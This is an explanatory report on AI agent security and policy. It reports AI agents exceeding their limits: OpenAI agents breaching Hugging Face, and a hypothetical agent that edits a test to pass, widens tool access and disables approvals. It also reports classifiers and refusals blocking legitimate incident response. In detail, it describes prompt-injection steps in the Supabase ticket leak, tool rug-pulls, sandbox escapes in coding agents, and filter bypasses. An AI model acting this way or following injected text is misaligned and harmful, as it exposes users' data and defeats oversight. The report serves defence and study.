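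OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitor to better detect the behaviour seen in this incident, so testing it on that incident probably overstates how well it would detect something new.

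Staff also have to act on alerts. In June, they traced an alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. Under the new rules, the most severe alerts go to staff at any hour, and responders should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so it should take about an hour to go from detection to a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

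Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent containment failures as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also changing how it trains its models, including teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

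## How the harness itself can be attacked

In OpenAI's July evaluations, one agent accepted a message from another as permission to continue an attack. Outsiders can exploit the same weakness, because a harness that connects a model to files, web pages and accounts also exposes it to text that other people wrote. If the model follows instructions in that text, the agent may carry them out with its user's logins.

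*AutoPI* (2026) divides a model's context into the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as documents and tool results. The model should follow the system prompt and the user's message but treat the data only as information. Researchers call a prompt injection *indirect* when it arrives in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also counts emails, saved memories, and other agents' outputs as untrusted. Labels can mark such material as untrusted, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

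### From a support ticket to a data leak

In 2025, researchers at General Analysis demonstrated an injection against Cursor, an AI code editor, connected to a Supabase database through an MCP server. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes how the data moved:

1. An attacker submits a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI assistant. The application stores it in the database with the other tickets.
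2. A developer asks Cursor's agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The harness fetches the tickets and adds them to the model's context, including the attacker's.
4. The model outputs a request to read a private table of access keys. The harness runs it, because the agent's login can read the whole database.
5. The model outputs a request to add the keys to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

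Every query was valid, and the agent's login had the right to run it. The attacker lacked that right and used the agent's instead. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) points out that the database still enforced its rules on which rows each user may see, but the agent's login had privileges that bypassed those rules. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, so the case shows a possible attack rather than one known to have happened.

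Willison attributes such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's instructions, and a way to send data out. In this case, a single MCP server supplied all three. Setting the server to read-only would have stopped it from sending data out, although a second tool, such as a web browser, could still do so.

### Poisoned tools, altered tools and ordinary bugs

An attacker can also target the tools themselves. These attacks call for different remedies, so it helps to keep them apart from prompt injection through a document:

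| Weakness | What the attacker controls | What goes wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Content the agent reads during a task | The model follows it as an instruction | Limits on what the agent can do after reading it |
| Poisoned tool description | The text that introduces a tool to the model | The model follows instructions hidden there, perhaps without ever calling the tool | Review of descriptions before use |
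| Tool changed after approval | A later version of the tool | The new version keeps the trust given to the old one | Fixed versions, with a new review after each change |
| Software flaw | Input to faulty code | The code does something its own rules forbid | A patch |

Gertler and colleagues call a malicious change to a tool after the user has approved it a "rug-pull attack". For example, a user might approve a harmless tool for listing tickets, and its supplier might later make it send copies of the tickets elsewhere.

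An attacker can exploit a software flaw without the model making a mistake. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes one in Anthropic's reference server for Postgres, a widely used database system. The flaw let a caller bypass the server's read-only restriction and run any database command. Anthropic had deprecated the server in July 2025, but a month later people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week. Anyone who relied on its read-only mode to prevent a leak like the one in the Cursor demonstration did not have that protection. An attacker could also use an injected instruction to trigger such a flaw.

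### Flaws in widely used coding agents

Some flaws come from where a harness's boundary lies. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways around the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded it, without the agent breaking the sandbox itself.

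This works because some files in a software project determine which programs the code editor starts. An agent whose sandbox lets it write anywhere in the project folder can therefore influence programs that run outside the sandbox.

Other failures came from incomplete lists of forbidden operations, and from rules that classified a command as safe by its name alone, regardless of its arguments. In one case, the agent could send requests to a background service that had wider access to the computer than the agent did.

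The suppliers fixed five of the seven problems. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them, judging them difficult to exploit, partly because a user would first have to trust a malicious project. The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells a product for monitoring this kind of activity. They reproduced the escapes themselves, so their report is good evidence that the flaws existed, but it offers little evidence of how often attackers use them.

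### ClawSafety's comparison of models and harnesses

*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often injections succeed against personal assistants. Most of the tests used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that people run on their own computers with access to their files and email. The 120 test cases cover five kinds of professional work, such as finance and healthcare. In each case, the attacker's text reaches the agent through one of three channels: a *skill file* (a file of working instructions), an email that seems to come from a colleague, or a web page.

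Each case is a conversation of up to 64 turns, in which the agent does ordinary work before and after it encounters the attacker's text. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully completes the harmful action. Wei and colleagues ran each case three times, used the majority result, and intercepted any action that would have affected the outside world.

| Model | Harness | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall success of attacks |
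|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |

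Within OpenClaw, the choice of model changed the success rate by 35 points, far more than chance would explain. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or destroyed files. Only about 15 cases tested each action, so the true rate for either could be as high as 20%, though Wei and colleagues also failed to induce either action while developing the attacks.

The evidence on harnesses is much weaker. Sonnet's overall rate varied by 8.6 points across the three harnesses, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide between OpenClaw and Nanobot roughly one time in five. The number of cases is also unclear, because the percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw are impossible with 40 cases per channel but all possible with 24. If those two harnesses were tested on only 72 of the 120 cases, the different set of cases may explain part of the gap. The comparison also covers only one model, and other models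 may respond differently to a change of harness.

Wei and colleagues also refined their attacks over many rounds of testing on leading models, especially Sonnet 4.6. The rates therefore apply to a determined, practised attacker and overstate how often a typical malicious email would work. Newer models have since replaced all five. The threat is still real. Wei and colleagues cite a Unit 42 report on a malicious injection found on the web in December 2025, which they describe as the first confirmed case.

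Other studies found that the harness had a larger effect. In *CARI* (2026), attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 98.0% of the time in a minimal harness and 58.7% of the time in Claude Code. Success rates in Claude Code varied widely between attacks, with some still succeeding every time and others never succeeding.

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested the same Claude Opus model on the same malicious project in two harnesses. The model detected the attack in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet detected a different attack in every Copilot run but in none of the Claude Code runs. The study attributes these differences to Claude Code pausing before it runs a command and Copilot's system prompt putting more emphasis on security. Neither harness is safer against every attack, so an average over many attacks, like ClawSafety's,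 can hide large differences in both directions.

### Training the model and marking untrusted text

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the data they read, and this training now works well against familiar attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from a public competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

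The same researchers, at Google DeepMind, then tested seven models against AI attackers that could revise an injection after each failure. With up to 320 attempts per scenario, the strongest attacker succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon and in 90 to 99 against each of the other six models.

Resistance also depended on which model the attacker ran on. Over 150 attempts, Argon resisted the attacks in all 100 scenarios when the attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87 when it ran on Argon itself. A model that withstands today's attackers may therefore still be vulnerable to attackers that run on its successors.

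The test was severe in some respects. Google had switched off the defences outside the model, and a real attacker would rarely get so many tries with such detailed feedback. The injected actions were also harmless and unrelated to the user's task, so a model might have refused a plainly dangerous request more often. Training could also make a model less useful. As Wei and colleagues note, an agent is useful partly because it follows the instructions in a user's files, and a model that distrusted all of them would ignore a legitimate setup guide.

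A harness can help by marking which text is untrusted. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, compared several such methods on five smaller models, using tasks where attacks often succeeded:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Filter models designed for chat safety | About 44% |
| Paraphrasing the data before the model reads it | 41.9% |
| Markers around each piece of data | 25.7% |
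| Explicit instructions to ignore injections | 14.3% |

The effect on task completion varied by model. Markers lowered Gemma-3-12B's completion rate by 18.3 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 3.6. The explicit instructions lowered Gemma's rate by 16.9 points but raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's by 42.4, so developers need to test a defence on the model they plan to use.

Tests with fixed attacks can make such defences look better than they are. *AutoDojo* (2026) retested ten of these defences with attacks that adapt. One filter had blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. Supabase similarly found that wrapping query results in warnings to the model "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

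Stricter designs separate untrusted data from decisions about what the system does. Supabase recommends one called CaMeL, in which a privileged model controls the tools and a second, quarantined model reads the untrusted data. In the support-ticket case, the privileged model would plan to fetch and display the tickets, and nothing written in a ticket could add a step. *AutoDojo* found that some defences built into the system this way still protected against adaptive attacks.

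Separation makes the agent less flexible, because an agent sometimes has to change its plan based on what it reads, for instance when an error message explains how to fix a failed installation. Separation also does not ensure that the data is true. In one ClawSafety case, Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false finding from a web page and passed it on in a report to a vice-president. This required no forbidden tool call, since writing the report was the agent's task.

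### Credentials, network limits and approval

Defences that depend on the model's judgment can fail on any attempt, and attackers can retry. If an agent resists 99% of injections, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent malicious tickets will succeed. A login that cannot read the table of access keys would stop all 100 from stealing the keys, as long as the code that enforces the limit is sound.

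Supabase lets users make the server read-only, restrict it to one project and choose which tools the model gets. Its strongest advice is to connect agents to a test copy and never to live customer data. The case for narrow credentials rests on tracing where the data can go, not on a measured success rate. These restrictions also limit what the agent can do, since a read-only agent cannot repair a record and an agent with a test database cannot investigate a problem that occurs only in the live one. Anything the login can still read, such as other customers' tickets, remains exposed. Setting access limits in the database account is safer than setting them in the tool server, because a flaw in the server, like the one Datadog found, could not then remove them.

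Network limits block connections to addresses the user has not approved. They would not have helped in the Cursor demonstration, where the agent leaked the keys through the database connection it needed for its work. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, adds network and file restrictions, but attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at least as often there as in plain OpenClaw. One likely reason is that many ClawSafety attacks tried to get secrets into a document or an email draft, which requires no new connection. Network limits still help against programs that contact an attacker's server directly, but they also cut the agent off from online manuals and software packages unless someone lists each source.

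Human approval could have stopped the leak at step 4. A developer who had asked only for a list of tickets would have had reason to refuse a request to read access keys. Supabase recommends approving each tool call by hand but expects users to tire of it, and it warns that part of a request may be off screen. A harness that asks only about consequential actions, such as reading secrets or sending data out, gives the user fewer decisions to make.

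Consequential actions can be hard to recognise. In the escapes that Cohen and colleagues found, the agent's visible action was often just an edit to a project file, and a person could approve it without realising that another program would run the result. ClawSafety and *INFUSE* let their agents work without a person, so their figures don't show how many attacks human approval would prevent.

### Why a chat test cannot certify an agent

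A chat test usually checks whether a model refuses a harmful request from its user. In an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless, and the harm comes from a tool call that a chat test cannot detect. Wei and colleagues cite research in which a model refused a request in its text but carried out the forbidden action through its tool calls.

The agent's final answer can also look fine when an attack succeeds. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of runs that contained an attack, yet the attack succeeded in 26.3% of runs. It often treated the injected instruction as another step of the task. None of the 19 models explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so counting refusals, as chat tests often do, would reveal almost nothing about which agents were safe.

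Conversation length also affects how often attacks succeed. On a sample of eight financial cases in ClawSafety, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50.0% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% of the time in 64-turn conversations. Most chat tests have fewer than 10 turns.

Even the results of testing a complete agent may not apply to the same model in another harness. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in a minimal harness and repeated them in Claude Code or Codex, where only 22.4% worked again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second try in the minimal harness too, because each attack had succeeded in a single run. But the results from Copilot and Claude Code show that changing the harness can also make a model less likely to notice an attack. A test result therefore applies to one model in one harness, with particular tools and permissions, and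 it can become out of date if a supplier later changes a tool.

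## Whether safeguards and rules should apply to the model or the whole system

Developers and governments mostly make decisions about models by name, but controls can sit at five layers, each with a different operator:

| Layer | Who operates it | Example | What remains once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Leaving out attack material, or training the model to refuse | Both effects, until someone trains the model further |
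| Provider's filters | The company hosting the model | Blocking a request for an exploit | Nothing, unless a new host adds its own filter |
| Customer access | The hosting company, sometimes under government orders | Giving vetted security teams a less restricted version | Only the licence terms |
| Harness permissions | Whoever runs the harness | Letting an agent attack only a test copy | Whatever the new operator chooses to keep |
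| Deployment | The organisation running the agent, and the owners of systems it can reach | Network limits, logs and staff who can stop a run | These controls, on those organisations' own systems |

### One model sold as two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme in one of those fields.

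Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when the classifiers flag a cybersecurity query, most Claude applications send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Developers who call Fable from their own harness have to configure this fallback themselves. An agent may therefore start a task on one model and do part of it on another.

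After relaunching the earlier Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
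| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow |

In the second category, the difference between legitimate work and an attack is who is doing it and who authorised it. The text of a request often doesn't reveal either. A company testing its own server and a criminal attacking it could send identical commands. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests in Fable and uses its verification programmes to decide who may make them.

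Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, because a wide safety margin catches more of the harmful ones. At Fable 5's launch, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If 1,000 of a million sessions were malicious and the safeguards triggered in 50,000, including all 1,000 malicious ones, 98% of the interrupted sessions would be harmless. The average is also a poor guide to how often the safeguards would interrupt a security team, whose ordinary work consists largely of requests that look suspicious.

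Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards also interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the model scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results that reports this, and adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A misuse filter that moves an agent to the fallback model may therefore make the agent easier to attack.

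In the newer pair, Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This gap is small, but the benchmark is different from the one used for the earlier pair, so it doesn't show that the problem has shrunk. Anthropic lists cybersecurity scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, so the results don't show how much hacking ability the safeguards remove.

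### Removing attack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, planned to publish the model's weights, so filters like Fable's were of limited use to it. Instead, it tried to reduce the model's own hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

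Without the removal, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Retries might make up the difference, since two independent attempts with an 81% success rate have about a 96% chance of at least one success, which is higher than the model's score without the removal.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) calls Moonshot's account of the reduction frank, but notes that it came in a launch announcement and that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights were public. Even after the reduction, the model roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so it is still a capable attacker.

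Removing material from a model's training data has one advantage over refusals and filters, because a *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) cannot extract knowledge the model never learned. But a harness can put a manual or a published exploit into the context, and anyone with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Removing the material also makes the model less useful to defenders, who write exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous.

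Trained refusals are probably easier to undo. In an article about the earlier Kimi K3, Forkast says users can quickly remove safeguards from open-weight models. They can also copy the 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines with no internet connection, where the developer can't monitor how they're used. A company that hosts an open-weight model for other people can add filters and check its customers, so rules for hosting companies could still reach many users, but not an attacker with enough hardware to run the model privately.

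### What safeguards cost defenders

The Claude Mythos Preview model that Cloudflare tested lacked the extra filters of Anthropic's general products, but it still refused some requests because of its training. It refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, with the code unchanged. In another case, it confirmed several serious memory bugs but refused to write a demonstration exploit. Cloudflare got a different answer when it reworded the request. The model could also refuse a request in one run and answer the identical request in the next.

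Inconsistent refusals do little to stop an attacker who can keep asking. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one answer. A defender's harness can retry too, but only if it detects the refusal. Cloudflare concludes that a generally available model with these abilities needs additional safeguards because its refusals are too inconsistent to rely on alone.

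Additional safeguards can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, it first tried commercial models on hosted services. The analysis involved sending them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the services' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). It then completed the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

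Willison assumes the services belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI. If Fable's filter was one of those involved, it failed by Anthropic's own standard, since the published list counts log analysis and incident response as benign. Willison thinks such restrictions may make people less safe, because attackers can use open-weight models without them. The Hugging Face case shows that a filter can fail a defender when they most need help. It is weaker evidence that the restrictions make people less safe overall, because nobody counted the attacks that the same filters stopped.

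Verification programmes can help a security team that applies before an incident, but they are less useful to a company that applies during an attack. Smaller companies may not apply at all. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that high prices and changing access rules make it nearly impossible for them to use the most advanced American models consistently. The experts it interviewed were not very worried, because older and cheaper models already find many flaws. Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which Axios cites, found that at least one in five incidents hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees. About a quarter of those incidents involved an exploited vulnerability, so for most of these victims, a better flaw-finding model would not have addressed how the attacker got in.

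### What the US government restricted in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access to its other models could continue. The order was an export control, and American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

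Anthropic turned off both models for everyone, even though the order did not ban Americans from using them, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need ways to check users' nationality.

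Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

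On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that exporters no longer need a licence.

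The June controls are therefore no longer in force. Anthropic now sells Fable 5.2 to the public and decides through its own programmes who gets Mythos 5.2. But according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. An executive order from June also set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

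Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, which received a request rather than an order, limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners and planned wider access in the following weeks.

The June order shows a practical difficulty with rules that name models. The reported bypass concerned Fable's filter, but the order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to approved partners. Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. Under Anthropic's agreement with the government, officials will test future models together with their safeguards, which better matches the product people use.

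Anthropic has since proposed a 0-to-4 scale for jailbreak severity. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, as the bypass in the Amazon finding probably would have, by Anthropic's account. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that classes such findings as minor, but measuring the gain against other available tools makes sense. Measuring it this way also means that the right response to one model depends on what other models and harnesses can already do.

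### Duties for models and systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, so an agent would normally count as a system.

| Duty | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Documenting the model and its testing, and informing companies that build on it |
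| Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluating the model, reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Documenting how the components fit together, the tests and any planned changes |
| Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Building in automatic logs of events |

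Systemic risk here means the possibility of serious, large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing, whatever harness it later runs in. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk.

The two duties for high-risk systems come closest to covering the harness. A record of how components fit together would describe the model's tools and permissions, and automatic logs could show what an agent did. But the Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly based on whether it is used in areas such as hiring, policing and essential services. An agent that reviews source code would usually fall outside those areas, even with access to a company's entire codebase.

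The duties that apply to models also involve the harness when developers test a model. The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance. Under the code, they should draw out a model's full abilities when they assess systemic risks. They should match the tools, scaffolding and amount of computing to what likely attackers could use, and also test the model with tools like those it will have in normal use. These steps guard against a weak harness making a dangerous model look safe.

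The code applies to the model's developer, who can't anticipate every harness that other people will build. Another company may later connect the model to better attack tools or give it wider permissions. Unless that company modifies the model substantially or its product is high-risk, it probably has no comparable duty to test the combination. Gertler and colleagues find that laws in the EU, Colorado, California and South Korea require some documentation or transparency, but that none sets out a common record of the harness.

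### A proposed record of the harness

Gertler and colleagues propose such a record, with 15 required fields. For each release, a developer would name the harness, its version and the model it runs, describe the eight components, and list which parts may change. The other three fields would cover each run's starting configuration, every material change, and the state at the end. Particular industries could add their own fields.

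For the agent that checks the upload program, part of an invented record might look like this:

```
Model at start      Claude Fable 5.2
Network at start    No connections allowed
Permissions         Reading is automatic; editing needs approval

Change 1            Network: one software-package site allowed
  Requested by      Agent
  Approved by       Developer
  In force          Calls 212 to 230, then reversed

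Change 2            Model: Claude Opus 4.8
  Requested by      Provider's cyber filter
  In force          Calls 305 to 309
```

Without the second entry, someone reading the results would credit Fable 5.2 with work that Opus 4.8 did. The record would also show a gradual loss of control. Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then turns off the approval for that tool. Each change might look reasonable on its own, but together they remove most of the checks on the agent.

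One objection is that describing a harness could reveal methods that companies compete on. The proposal lets them keep source code and prompts private and publish a *hash* instead, which is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the file changes, so does the hash. An authorised auditor could then confirm that the company's file matches the published hash. The public could see that a prompt had changed but not what it said, so comparing two companies' harnesses in detail would still require an auditor.

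A harder problem is that companies update their harnesses often, so a description written by hand soon becomes outdated. Gertler and colleagues therefore want software to generate the record from the actual configuration. They also limit the record of each run to material changes, leaving out individual outputs and tool calls.

These limits would also reduce the cost, but nobody has published an estimate of it. Claude Code, the example in the proposal, does not produce the three run-level fields in the required form, so Anthropic would have to add them. Large teams of agents would make this harder. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents, and each may have different tools and permissions.

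A record is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. An agent that can turn off an approval may be able to keep that change out of the record. The software therefore has to store the record where the agent can't edit it, and a separate system has to compare the entries with the controls in force. A small company using an agent to fix its website is unlikely to take these steps. They make more sense for agents that can reach many customers' data or attack live systems.

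Gertler and colleagues compare their proposed record to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that the US government formalised under a 2021 executive order. They expect adoption mainly because leaderboards would require a record for each entry and large buyers would require one before a purchase. Attackers would not fill one in, but the record is meant to help customers, testers and investigators establish which controls a legitimate system had.

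### The case for each kind of control

The case for controlling models is strongest when an ability depends mainly on the model. In the tests of Mythos Preview, writing exploits depended more on the model than finding flaws did. Relatively few companies can train a leading model, while almost any programmer can write a simple harness. A provider's filter applies to every harness that sends requests to its service, including one built by an attacker. The provider can also withdraw a hosted model within hours, as Anthropic did in June.

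But a model's provider usually can't tell who owns the server an agent is attacking, or whether the owner agreed to the test. The company running the harness can know both, and it can limit the agent to that server. Such limits still apply if the company changes models, which matters when a government or a provider can withdraw a model without notice. In CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, the security company Tenable describes a harness that works with several commercial models to provide this consistency.

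CyberScoop argues that policymakers have focused on new models while companies built harnesses that increasingly determine what those models can do. It reports a test in which Cato Networks, a security company, gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber a harness, an attack machine and the login details for one low-level account. In six scenarios, the agents completed whole attacks and gained administrator control, in as little as 40 minutes. They did best when the harness supplied information about how to operate. The article includes no results for the same models without Cato's harness, so the test doesn't show how much the harness added.

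Rules for harnesses would do little to stop attackers, who can write their own harnesses. The rules are better suited to legitimate organisations whose agents might cause harm by accident or after a prompt injection. These organisations' duties should depend on what their agents can access. An agent that can read only one folder needs little oversight, whichever model it runs. An agent with administrator access to a hospital's network needs a tested sandbox, narrow permissions and independent logs, even if its model is much less capable than the best models.

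Developers of open-weight models have the fewest options. Their last effective decision is whether to publish the weights, and they can't reverse it if someone later builds a better harness. Their tests before publishing should therefore include versions of the model retrained on attack material, since attackers will be able to retrain it too.
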